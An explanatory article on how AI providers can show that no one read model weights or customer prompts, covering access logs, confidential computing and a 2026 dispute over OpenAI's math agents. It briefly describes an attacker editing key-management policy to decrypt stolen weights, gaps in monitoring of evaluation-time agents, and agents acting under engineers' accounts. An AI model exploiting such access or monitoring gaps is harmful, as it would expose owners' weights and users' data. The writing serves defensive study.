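# Verifying that no one accessed AI model weights or user data: confidential computing and access logs

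## Who can reach model weights and user prompts

A company that runs an AI model for other people keeps two kinds of confidential data on the same machines, the model's weights and the text and files that customers send to it. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company. Verifying non-access means giving an outsider, such as a customer or a regulator, good grounds to believe that nobody copied the weights or read the customers' material. The two main methods are confidential computing and access logs. Confidential computing processes data inside specially protected hardware so that, under stated assumptions, nobody else can read it. Access logs record who read what and when, so that unwanted access leaves a trace. How much either method achieves depends on who could reach the data in the first place, and in an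 ordinary hosted service many parties can.

### Weights, prompts and some cryptography

Model weights are "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", according to OpenAI in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation has 116.8 billion of these numbers and takes up 60.8 GiB, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. The biggest models have a few trillion, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

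A prompt is whatever the user sends, including attachments, and "user data" here means prompts and the model's responses. Inference is running the trained model on a prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. The hardware then multiplies those numbers by the weights, layer after layer, to produce the next token, and repeats the process until the response is complete. This arithmetic needs the actual values of both the prompt and the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted values, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

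Encryption uses a key to turn readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back. In the simplest schemes, both sides share one key. In public-key cryptography, the owner has a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The owner signs a message with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is infeasible in practice, so a hash can identify an exact program or document.

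Engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a disk. Data in transit crosses a network, usually under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. Data in use sits in a computer's memory while the processor works on it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine, so most of the difficulty is in protecting data in use.

### The path of a request

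Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. Her prompt and some of her source files start as plaintext on her laptop. If her employer supplied the tool, the employer may keep a copy. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, copies prompts and answers into a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search (Illingworth, 2026, *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*).

The laptop then encrypts the request with TLS. But TLS protects data only as far as the machine at the other end of the session, and that machine may not belong to the model's developer. Many coding agents go through an API router, a service that puts several AI providers behind one address and one bill. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router ends the programmer's TLS session and opens a second one to the provider. Between the two sessions, the prompt, the response and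 any passwords in the traffic are in the router's memory as plaintext. This is how such routers normally work and requires no break-in, though some routers have abused this access.

At the provider, the request first reaches a gateway or load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic over many servers. If TLS ends there, the prompt is readable on that machine. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post on its AI cloud, warns that such a machine may log thousands of requests while someone troubleshoots a fault.

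The request next reaches the API server, which turns the prompt into tokens and handles most of the request's logic. It then goes to the inference server, which runs the model on accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a Claude request has to be unencrypted on these two servers. The weights need to be readable only on the inference server, which fetches them from storage as an encrypted file, obtains the key and loads the decrypted weights into the accelerator. The inference server is therefore the only place where the prompt and the weights are both readable at the same time. The response returns to the laptop through the same machines in reverse order.

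The table follows an ordinary service, one without confidential computing.

| Stage | Who runs it | Prompt and response | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | User or employer | Readable | Absent |
| API router, if there is one | Intermediary | Readable | Absent |
| Gateway or load balancer | Provider or cloud host | Readable if TLS ends here | Absent |
| API server | Provider | Readable | Absent |
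| Inference server and accelerator | Provider, often on a cloud host's hardware | Readable | Readable |
| Logs, caches and chat histories | Provider, reseller or employer | Readable to anyone who may use the storage key | Absent |
| Weight storage | Model owner or cloud host | Absent | Readable to anyone who may use the storage key |

Traffic between these stages is encrypted, but an observer on the network can still see some details. *Security Model*, the documentation for an encrypted service from Cohere, another AI developer, lists the timing and size of requests and which model the customer is calling.

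### Who might get in

The model owner's own people are the first group to consider, and they often have routine access to prompts. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and a filter strips names and addresses, but OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that the setting that makes a conversation eligible for review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. This access is not a breach, but it means that the claim "nobody could read this" is usually false for a consumer chatbot, and that narrower claims about particular products or classes of reader are more useful.

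The owner's staff have a chance to access model weights before deployment, because a finished model normally exists unencrypted in the owner's storage before anyone packages it, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. An insecure backup can also expose the weights, even if the live copy is well protected.

The cloud host may also have access. AI companies rent much of their computing, and the host supplies both the machines and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. In a conventional set-up, the host "can read anything in host memory", according to Cohere. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also counts the host's other tenants as possible attackers.

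A reseller is either a router, which forwards requests without handling the weights, or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which hosts a copy of the model. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, copies each developer's inference software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see prompts or logs. This makes the reseller the operator, the organisation that runs the service. A policy change can also change who may read prompts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to consent to sharing their prompts with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, a requirement that Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* criticised at the time. Under the later rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts for up to 30 days, AWS staff may review them, and Anthropic receives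 nothing, with exemptions for some approved customers.

Outside attackers mostly try to gain the access that the insiders above already have. Apple observes that ransomware gangs routinely target administrators' credentials because these provide emergency access during outages. Model weights attract more capable attackers. RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for weights, and the top two are meant to withstand state-sponsored groups and the most capable nation-states. Such attackers may steal even the encrypted file and keep it until the key leaks or the cipher is broken.

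States can also demand user data from the provider, and lawyers can demand AI conversations in litigation, much as they demand email. Deleting the conversations may not prevent this. In 2025 a New York federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, some of them at users' request, according to National Law Review's *Every Prompt Leaves a Record*. A LessWrong essay, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, concludes that a subpoena cannot get data out of a provider if the provider cannot read it. That seems right for the content of prompts, though the provider would still hold whatever metadata it collects.

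Finally, software agents may have access. Xie and colleagues note that when a coding agent runs a command on a developer's machine, the command runs with the developer's authority. Similarly, if an engineer at an AI company is allowed to read production logs or change the rules on a decryption key, an agent working under that engineer's account may be able to do so too, and so may anyone who tampers with the agent's instructions. A company's statement that no employee opened a customer's prompts could therefore be true even if an agent opened them.

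### The three-party problem

Much of the technical literature considers only three of these parties: the model owner, the user and the cloud host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the model owner wants to keep the weights and the model's design secret without having to trust the other two, that the user wants the same for prompts and responses, and that the host wants to be able to assure both of them that it cannot see any of this. *Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating programs in the cloud, assumes "full mutual distrust", in which the host also distrusts the code that the others run on its machines.

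Two of these wishes conflict, because whoever controls the computer that runs the model can normally read everything on it. Moving the model to another party's computer therefore protects one party but exposes another. *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for private inference, points out that the usual arrangement today, running the model on a remote server, hides the weights from the user but doesn't hide the prompt from the provider. The user receives only the output (leaving aside attempts to reconstruct a model from a great many of its answers). If the user instead runs the model in their own data centre, the prompts stay there, but the weights are on hardware the model owner doesn't control. Bedrock's arrangement keeps prompts from the model owner but puts both the prompts and the weights on AWS's machines.

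Real deployments often have more than three parties. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists seven, including the authority that releases decryption keys and the developer of the application people use to reach the model. The application receives prompts legitimately, so if it logs them, no protection around the model will keep them private. The roles can also merge or split over time. Apple first ran Private Cloud Compute on its own servers and, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, has since extended it to Google Cloud, so a second company now provides some of the service's infrastructure.

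### Why encryption and permissions leave the operator able to read

Encrypting disks and network traffic protects the data from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but not from the operator itself.

When model weights are encrypted at rest, the service has to decrypt them whenever a server starts, without a person typing in a password, so the operator's software must be able to use the key. Companies usually leave the key with a key management service, which decrypts only for callers that its policy allows. This is safer than leaving keys in files, but anyone who can edit the policy can give themselves use of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, adds their own name to the policy and decrypts the weights without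 having to break the cipher. A dishonest administrator could do the same with their normal access.

Encryption in transit fails because an AI server has to process the message, which makes the server one of the endpoints. Apple gives this as the reason cloud AI can't use the familiar kind of full end-to-end encryption. Messaging apps can use that encryption to shut out their own operator because the operator's server only passes ciphertext along.

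Data in use is exposed during inference because the prompt and weights are in memory as plaintext, where the operating system and hypervisor that manage the memory can read them. The same software enforces access permissions, and the administrator bound by those permissions controls the software. Providers can write strict rules for emergency access, but Apple's engineers consider it exceptionally difficult to enforce limits on such access once somebody is using it. A new release of the service might also start logging prompts by accident, and outside researchers would have no way to notice.

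The best counterexample is AWS, which states that no one can log in to the host of its Nitro servers or read a customer's memory, and that maintenance staff can use only a small set of logged commands, none of which touches customer data. As a result, AWS engineers cannot debug some rare faults in place. Outsiders can hardly check AWS's claim themselves, but the security firm NCC Group has reviewed it, so it deserves some weight. However, the claim covers only access by AWS. An AI company that rents these servers administers its own virtual machines on them, and its engineers can read what is inside. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers with highly sensitive data consider locking out their own staff as well. For an outsider to be able to check that restriction, it has to sit beneath any software the operator can change. Trusted execution environments, areas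 of memory that the processor closes off even to the operating system, are designed for this purpose.

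## What it means to say that access was impossible, or that it did not happen

A company that uses such hardware to lock out its own operators can claim that its staff could not read a customer's prompts. Most companies can claim only that their staff did not read them, and offer their records in support. Evidence for the first claim must cover everything the system could have done, while evidence for the second need only cover what it did.

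### Runs, reads and log entries

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a standard way to make this exact. It describes one run of a system as a sequence of states, called a trace, and the system as the set of all the runs it can produce. A trace property is a condition that applies to each run separately, and a system satisfies it if every one of its runs does. Access control is an example, because it requires the operation at every step of a run to match the rights that the requester holds at that moment.

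The following terms are enough to define both guarantees. Let T be the set of runs that the system can produce while the stated assumptions hold (for instance, that the processor works as its maker intended). Let read(t, i) mean that an excluded party reads the data at step i of run t, and let t* be the run that actually happened.

- Prevention property: for every run t in T and every step i, read(t, i) is false.
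- Audit property: for every step i at which read(t*, i) is true, the log contains a matching entry.

With a prevention property, an outsider can conclude without looking at any record that no read took place, as long as the assumptions held. With an audit property, the outsider also has to check the log. For an empty log to show that no read took place, it must be complete (every read produced an entry) and unaltered (every entry is still there).

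The outsider can't observe t* directly, so the case that the log is complete has to rest on an argument, based on how the system works, that no run in T contains a read without an entry. That is itself a prevention property. A company that relies on logs therefore still has to make unlogged reads impossible, although this may be easier than making all reads impossible.

Both claims also depend on what counts as a read. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages. A system may have many ways to send a message, some of them at a low level, and the rule works only if its definition of sending covers them all. In an AI service, someone could read a prompt through crash reports, debugging tools or backups, as well as through the database that holds the conversations.

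### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's main result concerns run-time monitors, which observe a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the permission checks in an operating system work this way. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor observes only the current run. Once a partial run breaks the rule, no later step can undo the breach, because the monitor can't wait for later steps before deciding whether to stop the program. And every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, meaning that some bad thing never happens (the term isn't specific to AI safety). Monitors can't enforce every safety property. For example, no monitor can enforce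 a rule that nobody waits longer than ten seconds, because stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing.

"No excluded party reads the data" is a safety property, because a single forbidden read violates it permanently. Whether a logging rule is a safety property depends on its wording. "Every read eventually produces an entry" is not one, because a missing entry might still appear later, so the monitor never reaches a point where it should step in. "No data leaves storage until its entry is in the log" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by holding the data back. The order of logging and release therefore matters a great deal in the design of a log.

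Schneider requires two things of any such monitor. It must receive every relevant step the program takes, which security engineers call complete mediation, and the program must be unable to tamper with it. An ordinary operator's permission system fails the second requirement because the operator's own administrators control it.

### Information can leak without a read

Customers usually want the operator to learn nothing about their prompts, which is a different kind of condition from the operator not reading them. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a strict version called noninterference. Some users handle secrets and others do not, and noninterference requires that removing everything the first group typed would leave the second group's view of the system unchanged. Whether a given run is acceptable therefore depends on other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a whole set of runs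 a hyperproperty, and every information-flow policy they examined was one.

An access log can't establish that a provider's staff learned nothing about a response. Suppose that staff can see the size of each encrypted response but not its text. Service A pads every response to 4,096 bytes, while service B sends each response at its natural length. If a customer of service B receives a response of exactly 4,096 bytes, the events of that run are the same as in a run of service A, and the access log is empty in both. Yet staff can learn something about the response from its size only in service B. This difference depends entirely on what sizes other responses would have had, so no record of this one run, however detailed, can reveal it.

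Engineers can get around part of the problem by enforcing a stricter rule than they need. Schneider notes that monitors sold as preventing information flow actually enforce a safety property that implies the absence of a flow, and so also forbid some harmless runs. Padding every response is one such rule. An outsider who wants to confirm that the rule covers every run has to examine the program instead of its records. The outsider also needs to know that the provider is running that same program. Attestation, a signed hardware statement about the loaded software, is meant to show this.

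An update that only removes behaviours from a system can break an information-flow guarantee, though it can never break a trace property such as "no excluded reads". Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the policy that possible outputs should not depend on secrets. A version that always outputs the secret bit reveals the secret, even though every run of it was already a possible run of the original. A reviewer who approved the design of a service would therefore have to look again at what the provider built.

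### Why prevention cannot come afterwards

Protection that a company installs today can't show whether anyone read its model weights or user data last month. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines Schneider's theory by separating the actions a mechanism can control from those it can only observe. A mechanism installed after a read could neither have controlled nor observed it.

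Suppose a company moves its models into trusted execution environments in October. From then on, it may be able to show that its engineers cannot copy the weights. But an engineer who copied them in September still has them, and changing the encryption key does not affect a copy that is already decrypted. Nor can the move undo someone having read a user's conversation in September. To show what happened that month, the company has only the records it was keeping at the time. If it was keeping none, it can offer little beyond the word of its staff. Logs are therefore worth having even for a company that plans to replace them with something stronger.

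### How much a clean log is worth

Real logs miss some accesses, so an empty log lowers the probability of a read without bringing it to zero. Let p be the probability, before anyone opens the log, that an excluded party accessed the data during the period in question. Let c be the share of such accesses that would leave an entry for the auditor to find. A clean log can then come about in two ways. Either there was an access and the log missed it, which has probability p(1 − c), or there was no access, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an access took place despite the clean log is

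p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

With p = 0.05 and c = 0.9, this is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5%. With c = 0.2, it is 0.04 / 0.99, or about 4%, barely below the initial 5%. A clean log multiplies the odds of an access by 1 − c. The table also includes a more suspicious outsider, who starts with p = 0.5.

| Share of accesses the log catches (c) | Chance of access after a clean log, starting from 5% | Chance of access after a clean log, starting from 50% |
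|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 1% |

The numbers are only illustrations, and the formula assumes that the log produces no false alarms. Real logs are full of legitimate reads, so "clean" has to mean that the auditor could account for every entry, and an auditor who accepts poor explanations lowers c. The formula also assumes that p comes from something other than the log, such as the number of people with access and their motives, and that c is the same for everyone.

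The assumption of a single c is the weakest. Suppose that half of all likely intruders are ordinary staff, whom the log detects 90% of the time, and half are administrators who can switch logging off, whom it detects 10% of the time. Overall c is then 0.5, and a clean log lowers the 5% only to 2.6%. Administrators account for nine in ten of the accesses that the log misses, so improving the log for ordinary staff would help little. An administrator with something to hide also has a reason to turn the log off, so c is probably lower for deliberate misuse than for the careless access that makes up most tests of a log.

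Repeated access doesn't always make detection more likely. If each read has an independent 50% chance of leaving a log entry, someone who reads three times has only a one-in-eight chance of leaving none. But if that person has turned off logging, none of the reads will be recorded. A thief also needs to copy model weights only once. Auditors can test how complete a log is, but the result applies to insiders only if the tests include someone with an insider's privileges.

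### Reading data and training on it

In everyday speech, accessing a conversation means opening and reading it. In an AI service, programs also read conversations constantly, starting with the model that answers the prompt. Software that screens for abuse may read them too, as may an agent working under an engineer's account. Training a model on a conversation adjusts the model's weights, and its behaviour may afterwards reflect what the conversation contained. That effect does not depend on anyone opening the conversation again, and deleting the conversation does not remove the effect from the weights.

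Training a model on a conversation requires a program to read it, but not a person. A company can therefore truthfully state that no employee looked at a customer's work even though a model learned from it. The program may also have read the data weeks before the project that benefited from it began, so a log covering only that project would show no access.

Companies often remove names and other identifiers from conversations before training on them, a step called de-identification. The Indian Express points out that this does not necessarily remove the ideas, and that OpenAI has not made its exact process public. Removing the name from a medical history protects much of the person's privacy, but an unpublished mathematical argument is just as useful without its author's name.

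If a conversation never entered the training data, it can't have helped the model through training. If it did enter, whether it helped depends on how the actual training run compares with one without that conversation. An access log can provide evidence about whether the conversation entered the training data, but not about whether the model would have done as well without it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

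In September 2026 a dispute between two mathematicians and OpenAI depended on these distinctions. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, had spent most of a year on equations that describe how fluids move, with help from several AI models, including those in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) reports that on 7 September they announced a "blow-up" result for the forced Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. In a blow-up, the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The next day OpenAI announced a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, also with a smooth force. Solving that problem carries a $1 million prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

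OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September, its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents ran on a new internal model and could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It also said it was unlikely, but could not be ruled out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models.

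*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a public statement in which Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI's representatives told him that the model did not look up user data. He writes that he asked again about training and got no answer. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts. But the choice of the forced version alarmed him, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route and did not think a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone.

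The resemblance between the two projects is weaker evidence than it looks. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the strategy of adding a force, so OpenAI's agents had a public source for the idea. OpenAI says it gave both the forced and the unforced versions of the problem to separate groups. It also argues that the proofs differ significantly, and that its agents solved the unforced Euler problem, whereas the pair had solved the forced one. These points are evidence against an agent having copied the drafts, but much weaker evidence against a model having become slightly better at this kind of mathematics by training on them.

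OpenAI's denial contains several claims, and each would need its own evidence. One is that no researcher looked at the pair's sessions, which OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said publicly, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Checking this would require records of every access to the two accounts' stored conversations, by staff, contractors or software acting for them, going back to before the rumours started. OpenAI's post includes no such records, and even records that showed no access would be weak evidence if they were incomplete. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, has argued that the team could not have contributed to the mathematics because it had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. This makes deliberate steering by an expert less likely, but someone could still have pasted in a passage they did not understand.

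Checking the claim that no agent saw the drafts would require different records, namely the agents' own logs, the prompts they received and the contents of their stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says that it offered to show the pair all the prompts. These would need to include the later ones, since OpenAI used Codex to gather insights from some groups of agents and pass them to others. Brown also said that the model ran on high-security machines without live web access. If those machines had no connection to stored user data, the agents could not have reached it, which would be better evidence than any log, but an outsider would have to confirm how OpenAI had configured the machines on those days. There is some reason for caution about the monitoring, because Brown said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models and not during evaluations, and TNW adds that no monitoring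 system caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki.

Whether the drafts went into training depends first on which product the pair used. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not by default train on what enterprise customers enter, and that users of personal accounts can opt out. The newsletter article *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the same rules for Codex. A record that the accounts were on an excluded plan, and proof that the exclusion worked, would nearly settle the question. Otherwise the evidence would have to be a list of the conversations that went into the internal model and into any earlier model or data it was built from.

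The dates don't settle whether OpenAI's new model was trained on the pair's drafts, because the company had been training it since 28 August and the pair's breakthrough came on 15 August, after months of earlier drafts. De-identification may make the check harder, because it removes the link between an account and its data. The pair could give OpenAI distinctive passages to search for, but a search might miss material that the company had rewritten or summarised. If the search found the drafts, only a comparison with a model trained without them could show whether they had made a difference, and training a frontier model a second time is hardly practical. Vijay Keswani of the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that there are no reliable tools for tracing how a model arrived at an output.

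On the public evidence, direct access seems unlikely. OpenAI's denial is specific, and a false one would be risky because US regulators can treat misleading privacy statements as a deceptive practice, as Im notes. The training question is open by OpenAI's own account, though no public evidence shows that the drafts helped. Both answers rest mainly on what the company has chosen to disclose.

An earlier case had the same gap. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, wrote to OpenAI researchers after the company announced a result in his field in August. He asked whether his ChatGPT conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. He received a one-line reply saying that this did not happen. Thom now argues that the reply answered only the second question, about direct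 access. He had switched off training on his conversations on 29 June, but the setting does not cover earlier conversations, and users can't check that it works. He does not claim to have proof that his conversations were used, and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

In October OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the release included the model's reasoning but left out the prompts, which OpenAI's advisory group had recommended publishing. Buckmaster still has access to Codex, but according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*, he no longer enters ideas he considers original.

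## How confidential computing keeps the operator out

Users such as Buckmaster and Thom have to rely on what OpenAI tells them, partly because the operator of an ordinary AI service can read anything in its servers' memory. Confidential computing prevents this for data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which can be a part of a processor or a virtual machine running on it. The operator still owns the machine, runs most of its software and can switch it off. But the processor enforces limits on reading the TEE's memory, and an administrator can't override them with a password.

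### How the hardware closes off the data

A processor has to work on plaintext, so data in a TEE is readable inside the chip. Circuits on the processor encrypt the data when it moves out to the computer's memory and decrypt it when it comes back. The key stays inside the processor, where the operating system and the hypervisor can't reach it. Someone who removes a memory module or taps its wiring should therefore get only ciphertext.

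Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor, which could have the same processor fetch the data and decrypt it. The processor therefore also checks where each memory request comes from, and supplies plaintext only to software inside the TEE. The hypervisor can still assign memory and processor time to the TEE, but it can't read the TEE's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that this check has to be in hardware because, if a component of the operating system did it, an administrator could load another component to bypass the check. The hardware also disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters inside the TEE, which would otherwise let the operator watch the program run.

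Isolation is of little use if the operator can load a program that copies every prompt to a file, so the hardware also keeps a record of the software it loads. In a measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next piece before starting it, and the hardware combines that hash with a running value. If m is the running value, s is the next piece and H is the hash function, the new value is H(m, H(s)). The final value is called the measurement, and changing, adding or reordering any piece gives a different one. The hardware then signs the measurement to produce the attestation. Anthropic's design uses a trusted platform module, a small security component, to take the measurement. Newer Intel and AMD processors can also measure a virtual machine themselves.

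Most large AI models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor (CPU), so the protection has to cover them too. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes how NVIDIA's GPUs do this. The GPU can't read the TEE's private memory, so software in the TEE encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both devices can reach. The GPU copies the encrypted data and decrypts it internally. Commands and programs for the GPU travel the same way, with a cryptographic check that detects any tampering. The host carries all this traffic but can't read it.

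The GPU also needs a protected mode, or the operator could read the data once it reached the GPU. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from its memory and turns off its debugging and performance-measuring features. It can also sign an attestation report about itself. NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at the factory, and no software or firmware can read that key. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's before the virtual machine receives any secrets.

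NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the cloud provider, the host's operating system and the hypervisor as untrusted, but accepts that they can still refuse to run a program or stop it halfway. The hardware also doesn't protect against flaws in the program inside the TEE. For example, it won't stop that program from writing prompts to an outside log.

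### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

TEEs differ in how much software they enclose. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect all or part of a single program, called an enclave, and leave the operating system outside. This keeps the trusted computing base small, meaning that few components have to work correctly for the guarantee to hold. But an enclave has to leave its protected state whenever it needs the operating system, for example to read a file. *Confidential LLM Inference* addressed this with Gramine, a thin layer that runs inside the enclave, handles many such requests there and encrypts stored files automatically.

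Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP instead protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Developers can run ordinary Linux and ordinary AI software in it, and *Confidential LLM Inference* found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX. But users have to trust the virtual machine's entire operating system and services, since a flaw in any of them could expose the data. Developers must also add some protections themselves, such as disk encryption.

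GPU protection builds on a CPU TEE, so it adds to the trusted computing base. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The H100 stops the host's software from reading GPU memory but doesn't encrypt it, so the memory chips hold plaintext. It also leaves NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs, unprotected. When a model is spread over several H100s, data passing between them must therefore go through the host to stay encrypted, which is slow. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that Blackwell also encrypts GPU memory, but NVIDIA's post on Blackwell describes only the encryption of the links.

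| Technology | Protected unit | Trusted software | What the hardware encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | All or part of one program | The program and a thin supporting layer | Memory and links between CPUs |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its operating system and everything running on it | Memory and, on Intel's chips, links between CPUs |
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100) | A GPU used by a confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine's software and the GPU's firmware | Traffic between CPU and GPU |
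| NVIDIA Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Up to eight GPUs used by a confidential virtual machine | The same as for Hopper | Traffic between CPU and GPU and among GPUs |

### The Anthropic and Irregular design

In June 2025 Anthropic and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, published a design for running a model like Claude with these tools. As in the ordinary service, the API server and the inference server both need the prompt in plaintext, and only the inference server needs the weights. The API server encrypts the prompt again before passing it on, but the main change is in the inference server. Most of its software handles only ciphertext. A small program called the loader, in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the prompt and the weights, sends them to the accelerator, and encrypts the response before returning it. If the loader works correctly, engineers can keep changing the software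 that handles only ciphertext without putting the data at risk.

The loader contains no secrets of its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making it generic, so that the same program can load many models and rarely needs an update. They also want the parties who depend on the loader to be able to read its source code, because it must be able to decrypt everything. A TEE would also run a loader that sent the weights to anyone who asked.

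Programs running on the accelerator could leak data too. In the version that Anthropic was building, the loader accepts these programs only if the company's build server has signed them, and the server signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. This would stop one dishonest engineer, but it would not stop Anthropic as a whole, because Anthropic runs the build server and employs the reviewers.

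The connection to the accelerator is the weakest part of the design. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two approaches. If the accelerator has its own protected mode, the data can stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. If the accelerator also holds the key, no program on the CPU needs access to the plaintext. With other accelerators, the hardware or hypervisor can reserve the device for the TEE, but the data crosses the connection unencrypted, which the white paper calls "not airtight".

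Anthropic wanted a design that would also work with accelerators that do not fully support confidential computing. It considered the methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator immature, and planned in the meantime to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and data centre. That version would therefore protect weights and prompts from an intruder in the untrusted part of Anthropic's own servers, but not from a malicious cloud host.

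### Tying decryption to approved software

After training, the model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A second key, which stays inside a key management service, encrypts the data key, so the encrypted data key can safely be stored beside the weights. The owner should then destroy every unencrypted copy of the weights, because a thief would look for those first. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside a TEE as well, so that not even the owner's staff have direct access to the weights.

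The loader obtains the data key in five steps:

1. The loader starts inside a TEE, fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, and creates a temporary key pair. The private half never leaves the TEE.
2. The hardware signs an attestation containing the loader's measurement and the temporary public key.
3. The loader sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service, using a secure connection that passes through the untrusted host.
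4. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with those it has approved. If they match, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key.
5. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The host relays these messages but can't decrypt the reply, because it lacks the temporary private key. It can't substitute its own public key either, since that would invalidate the hardware's signature. If the operator alters the loader, the measurement no longer matches and the key service withholds the decryption key. An administrator's account on the inference server is therefore no longer enough to decrypt the weights.

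The key service's list of approved measurements matters as much as the key itself, because anyone who can edit the list can approve a loader that leaks. Of the three places Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare for running the service, the cloud host's own key service is the most convenient. Some hosts' key services already support rules based on attestation, but the host, or someone who hijacks the right account, could bypass those rules. A key service on the model owner's own machine avoids this problem, but the owner has to build it securely and check attestations correctly, which is hard.

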